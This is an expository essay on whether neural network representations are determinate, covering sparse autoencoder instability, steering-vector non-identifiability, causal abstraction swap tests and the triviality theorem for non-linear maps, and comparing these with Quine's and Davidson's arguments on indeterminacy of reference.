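Leask and colleagues asked whether any size of autoencoder gives canonical units, which they define as a unique, complete set of parts that cannot be divided further. They compared eight autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with 768 to 98,304 directions, and two trained on Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 and 32,768 directions.

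The first test inserted features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some insertions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the 1,536-direction dictionary had a feature for "make sure", while the closest direction in the 768-direction dictionary had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with it. Other insertions made the reconstruction worse because they duplicated features that were already there.

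Larger dictionaries also combined features. Imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six features, one for each colour and each shape, so a blue square activates two. A larger dictionary can have nine, one for each coloured shape, so a blue square activates only one. The sparsity penalty is therefore lower for the larger dictionary, even if the network deals with colour and shape separately.

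To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions learned by the first. It described each of 49,152 directions as a combination of about four more basic ones, drawn from a set of 2,304. The parts of the Albert Einstein direction included science, famous people and Germany. A language model given only descriptions of the parts picked the right original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. But the parts accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the original directions, so they left out much of what distinguishes those directions.

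Leask and colleagues conclude that training ever larger autoencoders is unlikely to produce canonical units, and they are uncertain whether such units exist. Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 directions on two large text encoders. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 directions had matches in all five larger sizes. Some broad features disappeared as the autoencoders grew and then returned in still larger ones, as their theory predicts. Both results may be right, because Peng and colleagues studied encoders rather than layers of a language model that writes text.

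A dictionary with "blue" and "square" does not contradict one with "blue square", because a blue square is both blue and square. The dictionaries would conflict about content if one implied that a state is accurate and the other implied that the same state is mistaken. Splitting or combining features does not by itself create such a conflict.

### Why the dictionaries disagree

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which two autoencoders trained on different amounts of data will eventually find the same features. Both must use the same objective, and the data must be sufficient to represent the layer's activity as a whole. Training must get close to the best solution, and that solution must be unique apart from the order of its features. If two autoencoders find different features, any of these conditions may have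 failed, but only the failure of the last would mean that the objective doesn't determine the features.

Too little data explains part of the disagreement. For one kind of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues compared dictionaries trained on small samples with one trained on 500 million activation vectors. Using the same strict standard as Paulo and Belrose, they found that the share of matched features rose from 2 per cent with 5 million vectors to 17 per cent with 25 million and 29 per cent with 50 million, although the smallest sample was enough for fairly good reconstruction. Two of the three matched pairs they print have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests the runs began from the same weights. If so, runs with different seeds might agree less.

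Some disagreement remains even with more data. For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 directions each. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's figures, partly because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder's direction had to match. About 52 per cent of features reappeared in almost every run, and about 10 per cent, the unstable ones, in almost none. Training on up to 10 billion tokens reduced the unstable share to about 8 per cent, where it levelled off.

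Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing unstable features damaged the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even though they removed four times as many unstable features to allow for how rarely those were active. Descriptions of unstable features also mentioned fragments of words more often.

The directions of the unstable features still covered much the same part of activation space in different runs, as if each run used different axes for the same region. The region's effective dimension was about 60 per cent of the layer's. To test the idea, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs.

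In this artificial case there was a fact about which 20 directions had produced the data, and the autoencoders missed it. A further analysis of the same data recovered some of the 20, so the data contained evidence that the autoencoders had not used.

In other cases, different dictionaries may be equally good. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B arranges some concepts along curves, such as the days of the week around a loop. When they moved an activation gradually from the Wednesday region to the Thursday region, the model's output also changed gradually. They argue that an autoencoder can cover such a curve with several equally valid sets of directions, which would explain some of the instability.

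Suppose a layer arranges the 24 hours of the day around a circle in a plane, with midnight at 0 degrees and 2 a.m. at 30 degrees. One dictionary has directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Each can reconstruct any point on the circle with at most two active directions:

- 2 a.m. is 1.15 times the direction at 0 degrees plus 0.58 times the direction at 120 degrees.
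- 2 a.m. is also 1.15 times the direction at 60 degrees plus 0.58 times the direction at 300 degrees.

If the activations fill the circle evenly, more data will not help us choose between the dictionaries. The theorem by Peng and colleagues doesn't apply, because three directions in a plane can cancel out. So there may be no fact about which three directions are the layer's features. But the point for 2 a.m. is at 30 degrees whichever dictionary we use.

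Researchers have several ways to make dictionaries more consistent. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, kept the ones that reappeared most often and trained briefly from that starting point. The resulting dictionaries reconstructed the layer almost as well as ordinary ones and contained far fewer unstable features. They also list remedies from earlier work, such as tying directions to examples in the data or training on text the model itself wrote.

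Consistency alone is weak evidence that a dictionary is right, since fixing the seed gives the same dictionary every time. In the GPT-2 experiments, autoencoders trained with the older sparsity penalty had under 1 per cent unstable features, but they reconstructed the layer less accurately than most others.

### Steering vectors that seem interchangeable

Another dispute concerns single directions. To steer a language model, an engineer adds a vector to one layer's activations while the model is writing, for instance to make the text more formal. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that infinitely many other vectors would have the same effect. If they are right, successful steering is not enough to show that the vector represents formality.

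Let *J* be the matrix that records how much each of the model's output scores changes when we slightly change each coordinate of the layer. Adding a vector *v* with strength *α* changes the scores by about *αJv*. The null space of *J* is the set of vectors with no effect on the scores, so that *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = 0 for any *v*<sub>0</sub> in it. For such a vector,

*J*(*v* + *v*<sub>0</sub>) = *Jv* + *Jv*<sub>0</sub> = *Jv*

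and steering with *v* + *v*<sub>0</sub> has the same effect as steering with *v*. We can multiply *v*<sub>0</sub> by any number, so there are infinitely many such vectors. In a two-neuron layer whose only reader is (1, 0), for example, adding (1, 0) and adding (1, 5) both raise the reading by 1.

The algebra is correct, but the proof requires a nonzero vector in the null space of *J*. By Venkatesh and Kurapath's figures, a model has around 50,000 output scores and a layer has a few thousand coordinates, so the dimensions alone don't guarantee that such a vector exists. They cite evidence that *J* has a low effective rank, but that would give directions with very little effect rather than none. The proof also requires the same vector to work for every prompt, and *J* varies between prompts, so a vector with no effect on one may have an effect on another.

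Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each trait they wrote 50 pairs of contrasting prompts and took the average difference in activations as the steering vector *v*. They then added a random vector perpendicular to *v* and used automatic classifiers to compare the outputs with and without the random vector.

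They report the differences as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores, and treat anything below 0.2 as negligible. With ten random vectors per trait, *d* averaged 0.119 for Llama and 0.131 for Qwen. A test with 50 random vectors per trait gave averages of up to 0.29. When they varied the type of prompt, *d* reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the ordinary prompts. They attribute this to the classifiers' high variance, which is an odd explanation because Cohen's *d* already divides by the spread.

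In another test, Venkatesh and Kurapath compared *v* with a vector from a different method, the direction along which the activations for the same prompts vary most. The cosines between the two ranged from −0.54 to +0.32, and *d* never exceeded 0.27 in size. The lowest cosine was for sentiment in Llama, where *d* was 0.19. They conclude that vectors pointing in nearly opposite directions can have equivalent effects. But a cosine of −0.54 is an angle of about 123 degrees, well short of 180. Its sign is also arbitrary, because a direction of greatest variation can equally well be reversed, which would make the cosine +0.54.

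These comparisons are hard to interpret without knowing how much steering changed the outputs. The reported effect sizes all compare one steered output with another. If neither vector changed the classifiers' scores much, the scores would be similar even if the vectors pointed in opposite directions.

The size of the added vector matters too. The random vectors in the main test have a length of 1, but *v* is a raw average difference, which can be much longer. If *v* had a length of 10, adding one of them would turn it by less than 6 degrees, so the effect would probably be small whether or not the added vector was in the null space.

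A supplementary test avoids both problems. It measures how far the model's scores for the next word move, and the added vector is as long as *v*:

| Trait | Llama, adding *v* | Llama, then adding a perpendicular vector | Qwen, adding *v* | Qwen, then adding a perpendicular vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119.12 | 64.36 | 43.73 | 40.93 |
| Sentiment | 87.67 | 61.84 | 67.56 | 62.79 |
| Truthfulness | 206.04 | 121.33 | 113.06 | 118.24 |
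| Politeness | 116.88 | 98.70 | 53.14 | 52.95 |
| Agreeableness | 119.98 | 85.01 | 75.66 | 64.64 |

The perpendicular vectors moved the scores at least half as far as steering did, and for Qwen about as far. If they were in the null space, their columns would be close to zero. A vector can therefore be perpendicular to *v* and still affect the output.

Venkatesh and Kurapath draw the opposite conclusion from this test, because replacing *v* with a random vector of the same length moved the scores even further. The ratio of the addition's effect to the replacement's was between 0.47 and 0.73. But the replacement also moves the activation about √2 times as far as the addition does, because random vectors in thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular to *v*. If every direction affected the scores equally, the ratio would be 1/√2, or about 0.71. The ratios for Qwen were between 0.67 and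 0.73.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate that 94 per cent of Llama's layer is null space, but they base this on how activations vary over 200 prompts, not on *J*. They acknowledge that they have not verified that the two kinds of null space coincide. With one activation vector per prompt, the activations can vary along at most 199 directions after subtracting the mean, so at least 95 per cent of a layer with 4,096 dimensions would show no variation, whatever the model did with those dimensions.

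Their conclusion holds up fairly well despite these problems. They argue that behaviour alone does not justify claiming that a steering vector represents a particular concept, and add that steering can still be effective. They do not say that the model's concepts are indeterminate, and even a perfect null-space result would not show that. For example, the reader (1, 0) gives the same reading for (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, 0.1), but this is no reason to doubt that the reading stands for animal-likeness.

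### An unreliable method, open evidence or no fact

When two searches find different features, the method may be unreliable. An autoencoder trained on too little data, or whose training stopped at a poor solution, can miss features that a better search would find. The rise from 2 to 29 per cent with more data fits this explanation.

Even with a perfect method, the evidence may also support several answers. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that an autoencoder that learns only by reconstruction cannot reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. Intervening on the network or collecting more varied inputs may still separate them.

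Finally, there may be no fact about which decomposition is correct. The argument for indeterminacy depends on this reading, and its unstated premise is that content is determinate only if one decomposition can be recovered. The premise's plausibility depends on what "can be recovered" means. If it means recoverable by today's autoencoders, the premise is false, because they failed to recover the 20 directions in the artificial plane even though those directions had produced the data.

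The premise is more plausible if it means that an observer who knew everything about the network and its surroundings could do it. But disagreement between two autoencoders doesn't show that such an observer would fail. An autoencoder is trained only on a sample of activations from one layer, without information about the weights that act on them, the network's training history or its surroundings.

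The premise also assumes that content belongs to the parts of a decomposition. The network's own readers respond to the whole activation vector. We can write (0.8, 0.6) as 0.8*a*<sub>1</sub> + 0.6*a*<sub>2</sub> or as *a*<sub>3</sub>, but the reader (1, 0) gives 0.8 in both cases:

- 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8
- 1 × 0.8 = 0.8

If high readings represent cats, they do so whichever sum the analyst chooses. A defender of the premise could reply that some contents belong to the parts of the sum, because later layers treat those parts separately. If they do, the later layers are evidence about which decomposition is right.

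An experiment could still support the claim that there is no fact about what the network represents. The rival decompositions would have to remain equally good after better training and more varied data, and predict the effects of new interventions equally well. They would also have to imply different contents, so that some state is a mistake under one and correct under the other. Finally, the network's history and surroundings would have to favour neither. The circle of hours could meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third because the same states stand for 2 a.m. under both dictionaries.

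As a control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found few stable features and many unstable ones. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well. Under the same conditions, the trained GPT-2 had a large set of stable features. This difference would be hard to explain if autoencoders were imposing arbitrary features on both models.

### Reporting equivalence classes

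In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) propose that researchers state how much their evidence establishes. This means specifying the quantity of interest, the interventions the claim is about and the equivalence class, which is the set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot tell apart. They say identifiability is about what can be recovered, "not about what entities exist", so a large equivalence class does not mean that none of its hypotheses is true.

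The class depends on what the researcher can do. Joshi and colleagues give the example of two iron filings, one magnetised and one not. Nobody can tell them apart by looking or weighing, but a magnet separates them.

For a steering vector, a report of this kind would give *v* and every vector that differs from it only by a direction with no measured effect. For unstable autoencoder features, it might give the region they cover instead of the separate directions, and for the hours of the day, it would give the circle. This takes more work than publishing one list, and some researchers would rather judge a tool by whether it is useful. Joshi and colleagues answer that knowing what the evidence determines helps predict when a tool that works in tests will keep working elsewhere.

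An equivalence class can contain different vehicles with the same content, as with the two dictionaries for the hours, or it can contain different contents. Joshi and colleagues discuss a method that learns from pairs of texts that differ in some respects. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs, the method cannot separate them, and a direction it finds might stand for a cheerful tone or the subject of holidays. Gloomy holiday reviews and cheerful reviews of tax software would help to decide which one it stands for.

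## Several algorithms that fit one network

Researchers want to know which features a network has and which algorithm it uses, meaning what intermediate results it computes and how it combines them. Several algorithms can pass the standard test on the same network. If they give an internal state different meanings, there may seem to be no fact about what that state stands for.

### Testing an algorithm with swaps

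Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task that psychologists have used with children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of pictures. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no if only one pair matches. A simple algorithm for this is:

1. Set *S*<sub>1</sub> to 1 if the first pair match, and to 0 otherwise.
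2. Set *S*<sub>2</sub> to 1 if the second pair match, and to 0 otherwise.
3. Answer yes if *S*<sub>1</sub> = *S*<sub>2</sub>.

Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a network implements such an algorithm. It needs an alignment map *f*, an invertible function that rewrites a layer's activation vector as a new list of numbers and assigns some of them to each variable. The test then goes as follows:

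1. Run the network on a base input, such as two triangles with a smiling and a frowning face. Here *S*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *S*<sub>2</sub> = 0, so the answer is no.
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair do not match, so that *S*<sub>1</sub> = 0.
3. Apply *f* to both activation vectors, and replace the base's numbers for *S*<sub>1</sub> with the source's.
4. Apply the inverse of *f* and let the later layers finish the computation.
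5. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Both variables are now 0, so its answer changes to yes. The network passes if its answer changes to yes too.

The score is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. Agreement is harder to achieve than a correlation between activations and *S*<sub>1</sub>, because it depends on what the network does when *S*<sub>1</sub> changes and *S*<sub>2</sub> stays the same. Geiger and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers could not match this algorithm to sets of neurons in a trained network, but could after rotating a layer.

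### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of the inputs *A* and *B* is true. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, so it was small enough for them to check a very large number of candidate explanations.

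In one search for circuits, they deleted parts of the network and checked whether the remainder still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then read each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, by choosing a threshold and counting activations on one side as 1 and those on the other as 0. The circuits had 45,543 readings that were consistent from layer to layer, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

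In the other search, they started with two formulas for XOR and looked for neurons that matched each formula's variables in swap tests. Both formulas had perfect matches, 159 in total.

Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings grew from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches between formulas and neurons grew from 8 to 3,700. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

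Méloux and colleagues conclude that the usual criteria do not guarantee a unique explanation. They leave open whether researchers need one, or could ever have one, and they do not claim that the neurons' content is indeterminate.

They count two explanations as conflicting if they propose different algorithms, or if they put the same algorithm in different parts of the network. Neither kind of conflict has to be a conflict about content. For one network they print the full results of a search over 56 formulas, of which four passed. Two of the four are:

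- not (*A* and *B*), and (*A* or *B*)
- not ((*A* and *B*) or not (*A* or *B*))

The variable for "not both" in the first formula and the variable for "both" in the second draw the same distinction with 0 and 1 exchanged, and they belong to the same neuron. Similarly, "at least one" in the first formula and "neither" in the second draw one distinction, which either of two other neurons can carry. The remaining two formulas use the same distinctions in the same first-layer neurons and add a redundant check, so all four formulas assign the same distinctions to the first layer.

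The choice between the two neurons for "at least one" is a conflict over where the variable is located. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under interventions need not show where each variable is. But if both neurons carry "at least one", the network has two vehicles with the same target, and the target is not in doubt.

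Some of the gate readings look harder to reconcile. In one circuit, a neuron is a "not both" gate if the threshold is −0.003 and a "neither" gate if it is 0.321, and these gates disagree when exactly one input is on. But together the two thresholds divide the neuron's activations into three ranges, for zero, one and two inputs on. The activation therefore indicates how many inputs are on, and the search forced these three cases into two values.

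Other interpretations of that circuit differ only in what a gate would output if "both" and "neither" were true at once, which no input can cause.

The circuit search also leaves out the fact that all the neurons are active together in the intact network. Each of the 85 circuits computes XOR when the rest of the network is removed. The search shows which sets of parts would be enough on their own, and a network with redundant parts will have many such sets.

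Larger models also have alternative circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of certain groups of neurons in pre-trained language models from three families. Alternatives were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst makes when looking for a circuit and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable, so redundancy doesn't explain every disagreement between circuits.

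### When any invertible map is allowed

Méloux and colleagues matched variables to neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function, however complicated. They proved that every algorithm for a task then passes every swap test on every network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
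- Different inputs always produce different activation vectors, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The proof in effect builds a lookup table into the map *f*. Suppose there are only four inputs, and *f* rewrites their activation vectors as (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 4). The first number belongs to the algorithm's variable and the second is left over, but either number alone identifies the input.

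If input 3 is the base and input 2 is the source, the swap produces (2, 3). None of the four inputs produces this pair, so the map's designer can choose which activation vector the pair turns back into. The designer looks up the algorithm's answer for this swap and chooses a vector that makes the network give the same answer. Doing this for all twelve mixed pairs gives a perfect score. The third condition ensures that a suitable vector always exists.

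The theorem doesn't show that training can find such a map, so Sutter and colleagues tested this on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models read sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other, and had to name the recipient. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names.

Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but a non-linear map aligned the algorithm with models of every size. The alignment was perfect for models with random weights, and somewhat worse for the two smallest models after training.

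The largest model began to master the task at about training step 3,000. An eight-layer non-linear map scored nearly perfectly from the start, when the model's weights were still random. Linear maps scored nearly perfectly only for the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance improved.

Models with random weights don't solve the task, so the theorem doesn't cover them. They can still score high because the test evaluates runs with a swap, and in those runs the map helps determine which vector the later layers receive.

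Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative without some assumption about how networks encode information. They regard this method as insufficient for interpreting a network, but they do not say that there is no fact about what the network's states represent.

### How a map can do the computation

The theorem shows that content is indeterminate only if we also assume that every invertible map is a harmless change of coordinates. If that were true, an algorithm that fits the network after an eight-layer map would describe it as well as one that fits after a rotation.

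The premise is true as long as nobody swaps anything, because applying *f* and then its inverse returns the original vector. But a swap changes the numbers in between, and the result then depends on *f*. If *f* is a rotation and the variable lies along a direction *r* of length 1, swapping it turns the base vector *h*<sub>b</sub> into

*h*<sub>b</sub> + (*r* · *h*<sub>s</sub> − *r* · *h*<sub>b</sub>)*r*

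where *h*<sub>s</sub> is the source vector. The analyst chooses *r*, and the network's own vectors determine everything else. With an unrestricted map, the result can be any vector that the designer likes.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the map with a circuit for the matching task that has two internal parts. *D*<sub>1</sub> is 1 if the first pair match. *D*<sub>2</sub> computes the final answer directly from all four pictures, and the output copies it. *D*<sub>1</sub> has no effect on the output, and no part of the circuit represents whether the second pair match.

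An invertible map can supply the missing variable. Let *S*<sub>1</sub> be *D*<sub>1</sub>, and let *S*<sub>2</sub> be 1 when *D*<sub>1</sub> = *D*<sub>2</sub> and 0 otherwise. Both variables then have the right value for every input. For example, if the first pair match and the answer is no, the second pair must differ, and *S*<sub>2</sub> is 0.

Now swap *S*<sub>1</sub> from 1 to 0 and keep *S*<sub>2</sub> at 0:

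| | *S*<sub>1</sub> | *S*<sub>2</sub> | *D*<sub>1</sub> | *D*<sub>2</sub> and output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 (no) |
| After the swap | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 (yes) |

The circuit passes because the algorithm's answer also changes to yes. But the inverse map, not the circuit, compared *S*<sub>1</sub> with *S*<sub>2</sub> when it computed a new value for *D*<sub>2</sub>.

The next weight matrix can absorb a rotation or a stretch, but not an eight-layer non-linear map. To compute the map's coordinates from the original activations, the network would also need those eight layers, which it doesn't contain.

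Geiger and colleagues still accept that a network implements any algorithm that fits it under some map, because the map gives an experimenter reliable control over the network. But they deny that every such implementation explains much, and they warn that loose rules for maps can allow too many claims about representation. So on their view, we may learn little about a network's content from the fact that it implements an algorithm.

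### Rocks that run programs

Philosophers made a similar argument before anyone applied it to language models. According to *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026), Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple program that moves between a fixed set of states.

Suppose a program goes through the states X, Y, X, Y while a rock passes through four slightly different physical conditions, *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>. If we relabel the rock's conditions afterward, defining X as "*p*<sub>1</sub> or *p*<sub>3</sub>" and Y as "*p*<sub>2</sub> or *p*<sub>4</sub>", the rock has run the program.

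The natural reply is that matching a single run of a program isn't enough to implement it. A computer that implements a program would also have gone into the right states if its input had been different, and nothing in the definition of X and Y ensures this for the rock. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes this reply and Putnam's rejoinder that if we can define states however we like, including by listing many alternatives, we can also match what would have happened with other inputs.

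David Chalmers proposed the stricter requirement that a system have separate parts whose causal relations match those among the parts of the program. Geiger and colleagues point out that the theorem by Sutter and colleagues is a stronger triviality argument, because swap tests already check causal relations between separate variables. Causal and counterfactual constraints are therefore not enough unless something also limits how we define the states. The mathematician Max Newman raised a similar objection to purely structural descriptions of the world.

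The theorem doesn't extend to rocks, however, since it requires a network that already solves the task.

### Restricting the map

The most common restriction is to linear maps, because neurons in the next layer can read a linear coordinate directly. This restriction also has empirical support. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) notes that concepts in deep networks often behave like approximately linear directions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) allows only linear maps of limited size in its definition of a representation.

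Requiring linearity may exclude too much, since Geiger and colleagues cite small recurrent networks that store sequences non-linearly. It also allows too much, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features*. They imagine giving a language model an extra neuron that records whether a sentence's subject is masculine (−1) or feminine (+1) but has no outgoing weights. Another direction controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

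Let the first coordinate be the idle neuron and the second the verb direction, with negative values for singular and positive ones for plural. A sentence about a man gives (−1, −0.5), and one about a woman gives (1, −0.5). Both correctly take a singular verb. Swapping the coordinate along the diagonal *r* = (1, 1)/√2 from the woman's sentence into the man's gives

(−1, −0.5) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 0.5)

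and the verb becomes plural. It looks as if the model uses gender to choose the number of the verb, although the gender neuron affects nothing. In a real model, Pythia 1B, a map only slightly freer than a rotation produced this illusion without any added neuron.

Two-digit addition is a harder case than English because the proposed algorithm is more plausible. A well-known benchmark had suggested that models might use a variable for carrying the one, and researchers used the same kind of map to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. When they deleted the plane containing it, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Deleting random planes left it at 99.12 per cent on average. This is strong evidence that the model adds without using that plane, although models can sometimes compensate for missing parts.

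Preferring simple maps helps to rule out those that perform most of the computation themselves. In the Pythia experiments, one- and two-layer non-linear maps eventually reached a perfect score as training continued, whereas the untrained model had needed a much larger map. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to weigh simplicity against accuracy. Simplicity also isn't always enough to single out one algorithm. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which a symmetry of the model exchanges the two simplest explanations, so they are equally simple.

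Requiring a map to work on new inputs is more demanding, but how demanding depends on how new the inputs are. The non-linear maps did well on unseen sentences, even in models with random weights, but failed when all the names in the test sentences were absent from the map's training data. Geiger and colleagues would also ask whether the algorithm predicts behaviour on new versions of a task. For instance, a child who uses the matching algorithm on shapes and faces should still succeed when arrows replace the faces.

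The restriction most relevant to content is that the rest of the network must use the information a state carries. Geiger and colleagues adopt three conditions for a state to represent a property: the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. A model with random weights may carry full information about the order of the names, but it fails the second condition because it has not learned to use that information to find the recipient. The gender neuron also fails the second condition, and the plane for carrying the one seems to fail it too.

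These restrictions work better together than alone. A linear map can link two unrelated directions, and if the link is reliable, a test on new inputs may not reveal that they are unrelated. Deleting the supposed variable can reveal this, because it tests what the network does without the map.

### What the restrictions leave open

Even with all these restrictions, one network can fit several algorithms. Many differ only in how much detail they include. An algorithm that computes *S*<sub>1</sub> and then the answer in a single step can fit the same network as one that also includes *S*<sub>2</sub>. Similarly, the number of inputs that are on in the XOR network determines whether both are on and whether neither is. These descriptions never conflict about whether a state is accurate.

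Approximate fits can produce a real disagreement about whether a network's state is mistaken. Suppose a network for the matching task treats a circle and an ellipse as a match but makes no other mistakes. One algorithm has a variable for "the second pair match", and another has a variable for "the second pair match, or are a circle and an ellipse". We can assign both variables to the same direction with the same linear map. When the second pair is a circle and an ellipse, the network's state is mistaken according to the first algorithm but correct according to the second.

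This is the disjunction problem again, and swap tests do not solve it. They favour the second algorithm because the network matches it every time. If such a match were enough to show which algorithm the network implements, no network could misrepresent anything, since we could always write its mistakes into the algorithm.

Geiger and colleagues accept that misrepresentation seems to depend on sometimes preferring the algorithm that fits less well. They suggest that this algorithm might be preferable because it is simpler, or because the larger system treats the network's response as an error and tends to correct it.

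On a function-based theory, the network's response is an error if the training data labelled circles and ellipses as different. But perhaps the data never included such a pair, and nothing corrects the network when it is given one. "Match" would still be the simpler description, but it is unclear why a simpler description should fix what a state means. There may then be no fact about which of the two the state represents, whatever coordinates we use.

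## Quine, Putnam and the comparison of reference with a coordinate system

Some philosophers have compared reference with a choice of coordinates. In "Ontological Relativity" (1968), W. V. Quine argued that we can't ask what a word refers to without a language in which to answer, just as we can't ask where something is without a frame of reference. Donald Davidson compared rival accounts of reference with temperature scales, and Hilary Putnam argued that we could reassign the reference of every word without making any true sentence false. These arguments are about words, and none starts from a fact about coordinates. Quine and Davidson used the comparison to explain conclusions they had reached on other grounds.

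### Gavagai

Quine imagines a linguist translating an unknown language without a dictionary. A rabbit runs past, a speaker says "gavagai", and the linguist will probably write down "rabbit". *The Hole Argument and Putnam's Paradox* (Cheng and Read, 2026) explains that a rabbit is present exactly when an undetached part of a rabbit is present, and exactly when a temporal stage of a rabbit (a brief slice of its life) is present. Pointing doesn't separate the three, because anyone who points at one also points at the others.

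The linguist could point to the ears, then to the feet, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The answer should be yes if the word means "rabbit" and no if it means "rabbit part". But to ask this, the linguist needs the local expression for "is the same as", which also has rival translations. If the speaker answers yes, the question could have been whether this is the same rabbit as that, or whether this rabbit part belongs with that one. Both translations fit the answer, because a different translation of "is the same as" compensates for the different translation of "gavagai".

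Quine concludes that there is no fact about which translation is right, not just that a linguist couldn't discover it. Nimtz (2005) stresses this and notes that Quine came to prefer the name "indeterminacy of reference" to "inscrutability". Quine assumes that only speakers' behaviour and their dispositions to behave fix what words mean. If these fit several translations equally well, nothing else can make one of them the right one.

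The argument also applies to speakers of our own language. I could interpret my neighbour's "rabbit" as "rabbit part" and adjust the rest of the neighbour's English to match, and someone could do the same to me. There then seems to be no difference between referring to rabbits and referring to their parts, which Quine considers absurd. He answers that questions about reference make sense only relative to a background language. If someone asks whether "rabbit" really refers to rabbits, we can ask what "rabbits" means in the question, and we need a further language to answer. In practice, we stop asking and take the words of our mother tongue at face value.

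Quine compares reference with position. We can say where a ship is only in relation to something else, and if asked where that other thing is, in practice we end the questions by pointing. In theory there is no absolute position, only the relations of things and coordinate systems to one another. Similarly, he thinks we can say how to interpret one theory in another, but not what a theory's objects are in any absolute sense.

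### Davidson's temperature scales

Davidson agreed that reference is indeterminate. Robert Williams (2012), in *Davidson on reference*, explains why with a tiny language of names and the word "runs". Suppose it has three names, for Asa, Beth and Carl. Asa's best friend is Beth, Beth's is Carl and Carl's is Asa. Asa and Carl run, but Beth doesn't.

The standard reference scheme gives each name its usual bearer. A twisted scheme makes each name refer to the usual bearer's best friend, and makes "runs" apply to anyone who is the best friend of a runner:

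| Sentence | Standard scheme | Twisted scheme |
|---|---|---|
| "Asa runs" | Asa is a runner: true | Beth is a runner's best friend: true |
| "Beth runs" | Beth is a runner: false | Carl is a runner's best friend: false |
| "Carl runs" | Carl is a runner: true | Asa is a runner's best friend: true |

The two interpretations agree no matter who runs. Only Asa has Beth as a best friend, so Beth is a runner's best friend exactly when Asa runs. If we reinterpreted only the names, "Asa runs" would be true when Beth runs, and an interpreter who watched when people accept the sentence would soon reject the scheme. Reinterpreting "runs" as well cancels the effect of reinterpreting the names, so the interpreter would have no such evidence against the scheme.

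On Davidson's view, an interpreter's evidence is about when speakers hold whole sentences true, and both schemes fit that evidence. He accepts that there is no fact about which is right, but doesn't find this alarming. Pietroski (1994), in *A Defense of Derangement*, quotes Davidson's comparison with measurement. If the numbers 1, 2 and 3 capture how much someone values three options, then −17, −2 and 13 do too. Multiplying the first list by 15 and subtracting 32 gives the second, so the middle option is still halfway between the others. Likewise, water freezes at 0 degrees Celsius and at 32 degrees Fahrenheit.

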